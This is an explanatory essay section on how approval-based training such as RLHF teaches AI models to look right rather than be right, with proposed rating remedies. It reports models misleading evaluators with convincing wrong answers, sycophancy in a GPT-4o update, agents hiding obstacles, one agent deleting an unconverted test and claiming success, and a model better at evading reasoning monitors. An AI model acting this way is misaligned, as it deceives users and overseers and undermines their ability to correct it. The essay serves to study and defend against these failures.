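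All of these mechanisms can affect an AI model even if it doesn't care about money or reputation, because training makes highly rated outputs more common and raters can reward the same behavior as the readers, the boss or the market. Raters may judge a model's general quality by whether it agrees with them, compare its answer with their own quick attempt, or score a plan long before anyone knows how it turned out.

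### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training rewards approval. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high scores from the second.

The researchers used two small models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with either a reward learned from people's judgements of such arguments or a more general one learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4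 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose in all three set-ups, although correctness barely improved in any.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
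| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

If evaluators approved 80% of right answers both before and after training, their approval would have become weaker evidence with the general reward, multiplying the odds that an answer was right by 1.7 before training and only 1.1 afterwards.

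The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. The students spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's attempt passed 58.3%. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

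These models had seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The result still matters because the researchers used ordinary training methods and never asked the models to deceive. A detector that had almost perfectly identified flaws planted in another model did little better than chance on these errors.

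Ratings can also teach a model to adapt to each person it talks to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by giving up a right answer when a user objects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, readers can split into groups with different expectations, each served by a newspaper that slants its reports towards them. A single chatbot can slant its answers towards each of millions of users, who have no common report to compare.

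AI graders may also have weaknesses that a model can learn. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

### Reports that leave out the obstacle

A model can also win approval by leaving things out. Evaluators of coding agents often read only the final summary of hours of work, so their rating covers a small part of what happened, and the summary can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

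OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this on a page headed "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. These results don't establish what caused the omissions, though ratings based on incomplete information would encourage them.

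Agents also oversell their work in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions that the research organisation Transluce examined. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Anyone who rated only that summary would have rewarded the agent for a job it had not finished.

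Ratings can reward an agent for hiding an obstacle if evaluators often miss the omission. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 for admitting an obstacle. If it hides the obstacle, it scores 1 when the evaluator doesn't notice and 0 when they do. Hiding then scores better on average unless evaluators notice at least 60% of the time. If evaluators give honest admissions 0.9 instead, they need to notice only 10% of the time. But an agent that gives up early and says so would then score almost as well as one that finishes, which is Prendergast's conflict between effort and honesty again.

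Evaluators can also ask to see more of the agent's work. In Zhang's example, either the reasoning or a line-by-line view of the changes to the test file would have revealed the missing test. But reasoning may become less useful for this. According to the system card's summary, as given in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A record of what the agent did, kept by software that the agent can't edit, doesn't have that weakness.

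### How much looking right is worth

An evaluator who is uneasy about a strange output usually compares it with the ordinary ones, which seem safe. Training on approval makes that comparison less reliable, because outputs that look right become less likely to be right. With the original 95% system, 855 of the 875 outputs that looked right were right, or 98%. After the training described at the start, all 1,000 outputs look right, but only 88.5% are.

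At an acceptance threshold of 0.9, an evaluator who still relied on the old figure would accept everything and lose on average. Nothing would seem wrong, because the complaints and puzzling cases that used to prompt a closer look would have disappeared. A rising approval rate could therefore mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned the evaluators' tastes. Checking a random sample of approved outputs would show which.

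Evaluators should narrow the gap in trust between familiar-looking outputs and those that still look wrong by trusting the familiar-looking ones less. An output that still looks wrong doesn't automatically deserve more trust. In the newspaper example, unexpected reports were right 69% of the time both before and after the slant, while the advantage of expected reports shrank from 28 percentage points to 23.

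### Changing what gets rated

The evaluator can start by separating the decision to act from the rating. A programmer who is too unsure of a patch to use it can leave it out of the software without telling the developer that it was wrong. More careful guesses wouldn't solve the problem, because the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model already reason perfectly and still get slanted news. The rating has to contain information about the truth that the evaluator's expectations don't.

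Developers can get that information by waiting for results or by verifying outputs before anyone rates them. They can also let evaluators abstain when they can't judge. The table applies each remedy to 1,000 outputs from the 95% system and assumes that training corrects every error the ratings identify.

| Rating policy | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training on ratings | 950 | 50 |
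| Mark down everything that looks wrong | 885 | 115 |
| Rate only the outputs people use, once results are known | 970 | 30 |
| Verify whatever looks wrong, then rate it | 980 | 20 |
| Mark down 20 provable errors and abstain on the other 105 that look wrong | 970 | 30 |

Delayed ratings can reveal errors that look right, since a program that crashes has failed however good it looked. The figure of 970 holds only if all 20 such errors eventually show. If only half do, it falls to 960. The developer also has to wait, perhaps until after it has replaced the model, and the result may depend on luck. People don't use the 125 outputs that look wrong, so those outputs never get a rating and hidden knowledge goes unrewarded. Trying a few of them where mistakes do little harm would supply some of the missing evidence.

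Some experimental evidence supports verifying before rating. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, the models were correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. For programs, actual correctness meant passing all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, instead of only the two simplest.

The main drawback of proper checks is the labour they require. If a quick rating takes three minutes and a proper check takes an hour, one verified rating takes as long as 20 quick ones. More ratings would help if raters made random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but if raters share a bias, more ratings only teach it to the model more clearly. Checking the 125 outputs that look wrong would take 125 hours and would keep the 95 right answers among them from being marked wrong. The remaining 20 errors all look right, so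 they would keep scoring well and training might produce more of them. Evaluators should therefore also check some outputs that nobody doubts.

Abstaining takes less effort and keeps evaluators from punishing what they don't understand. It resembles Prendergast's firm dropping the bonus and has the same drawback. The model learns nothing from the outputs that evaluators skip, and these are likely to be the hardest ones, where it most needs correction. Evaluators may also abstain too rarely, since AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know" in the experiment described earlier.

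A model could also learn to avoid low ratings by being obscure. If evaluators give visible errors a bad mark but leave incomprehensible answers unrated, training will favour the incomprehensible answers. Penalising obscurity would discourage this, but it would also penalise hidden knowledge, which is often hard to follow. The developer can instead pay for full checks on a random sample of unrated outputs, so that obscure errors still risk a bad mark and obscure correct answers can earn a good one.
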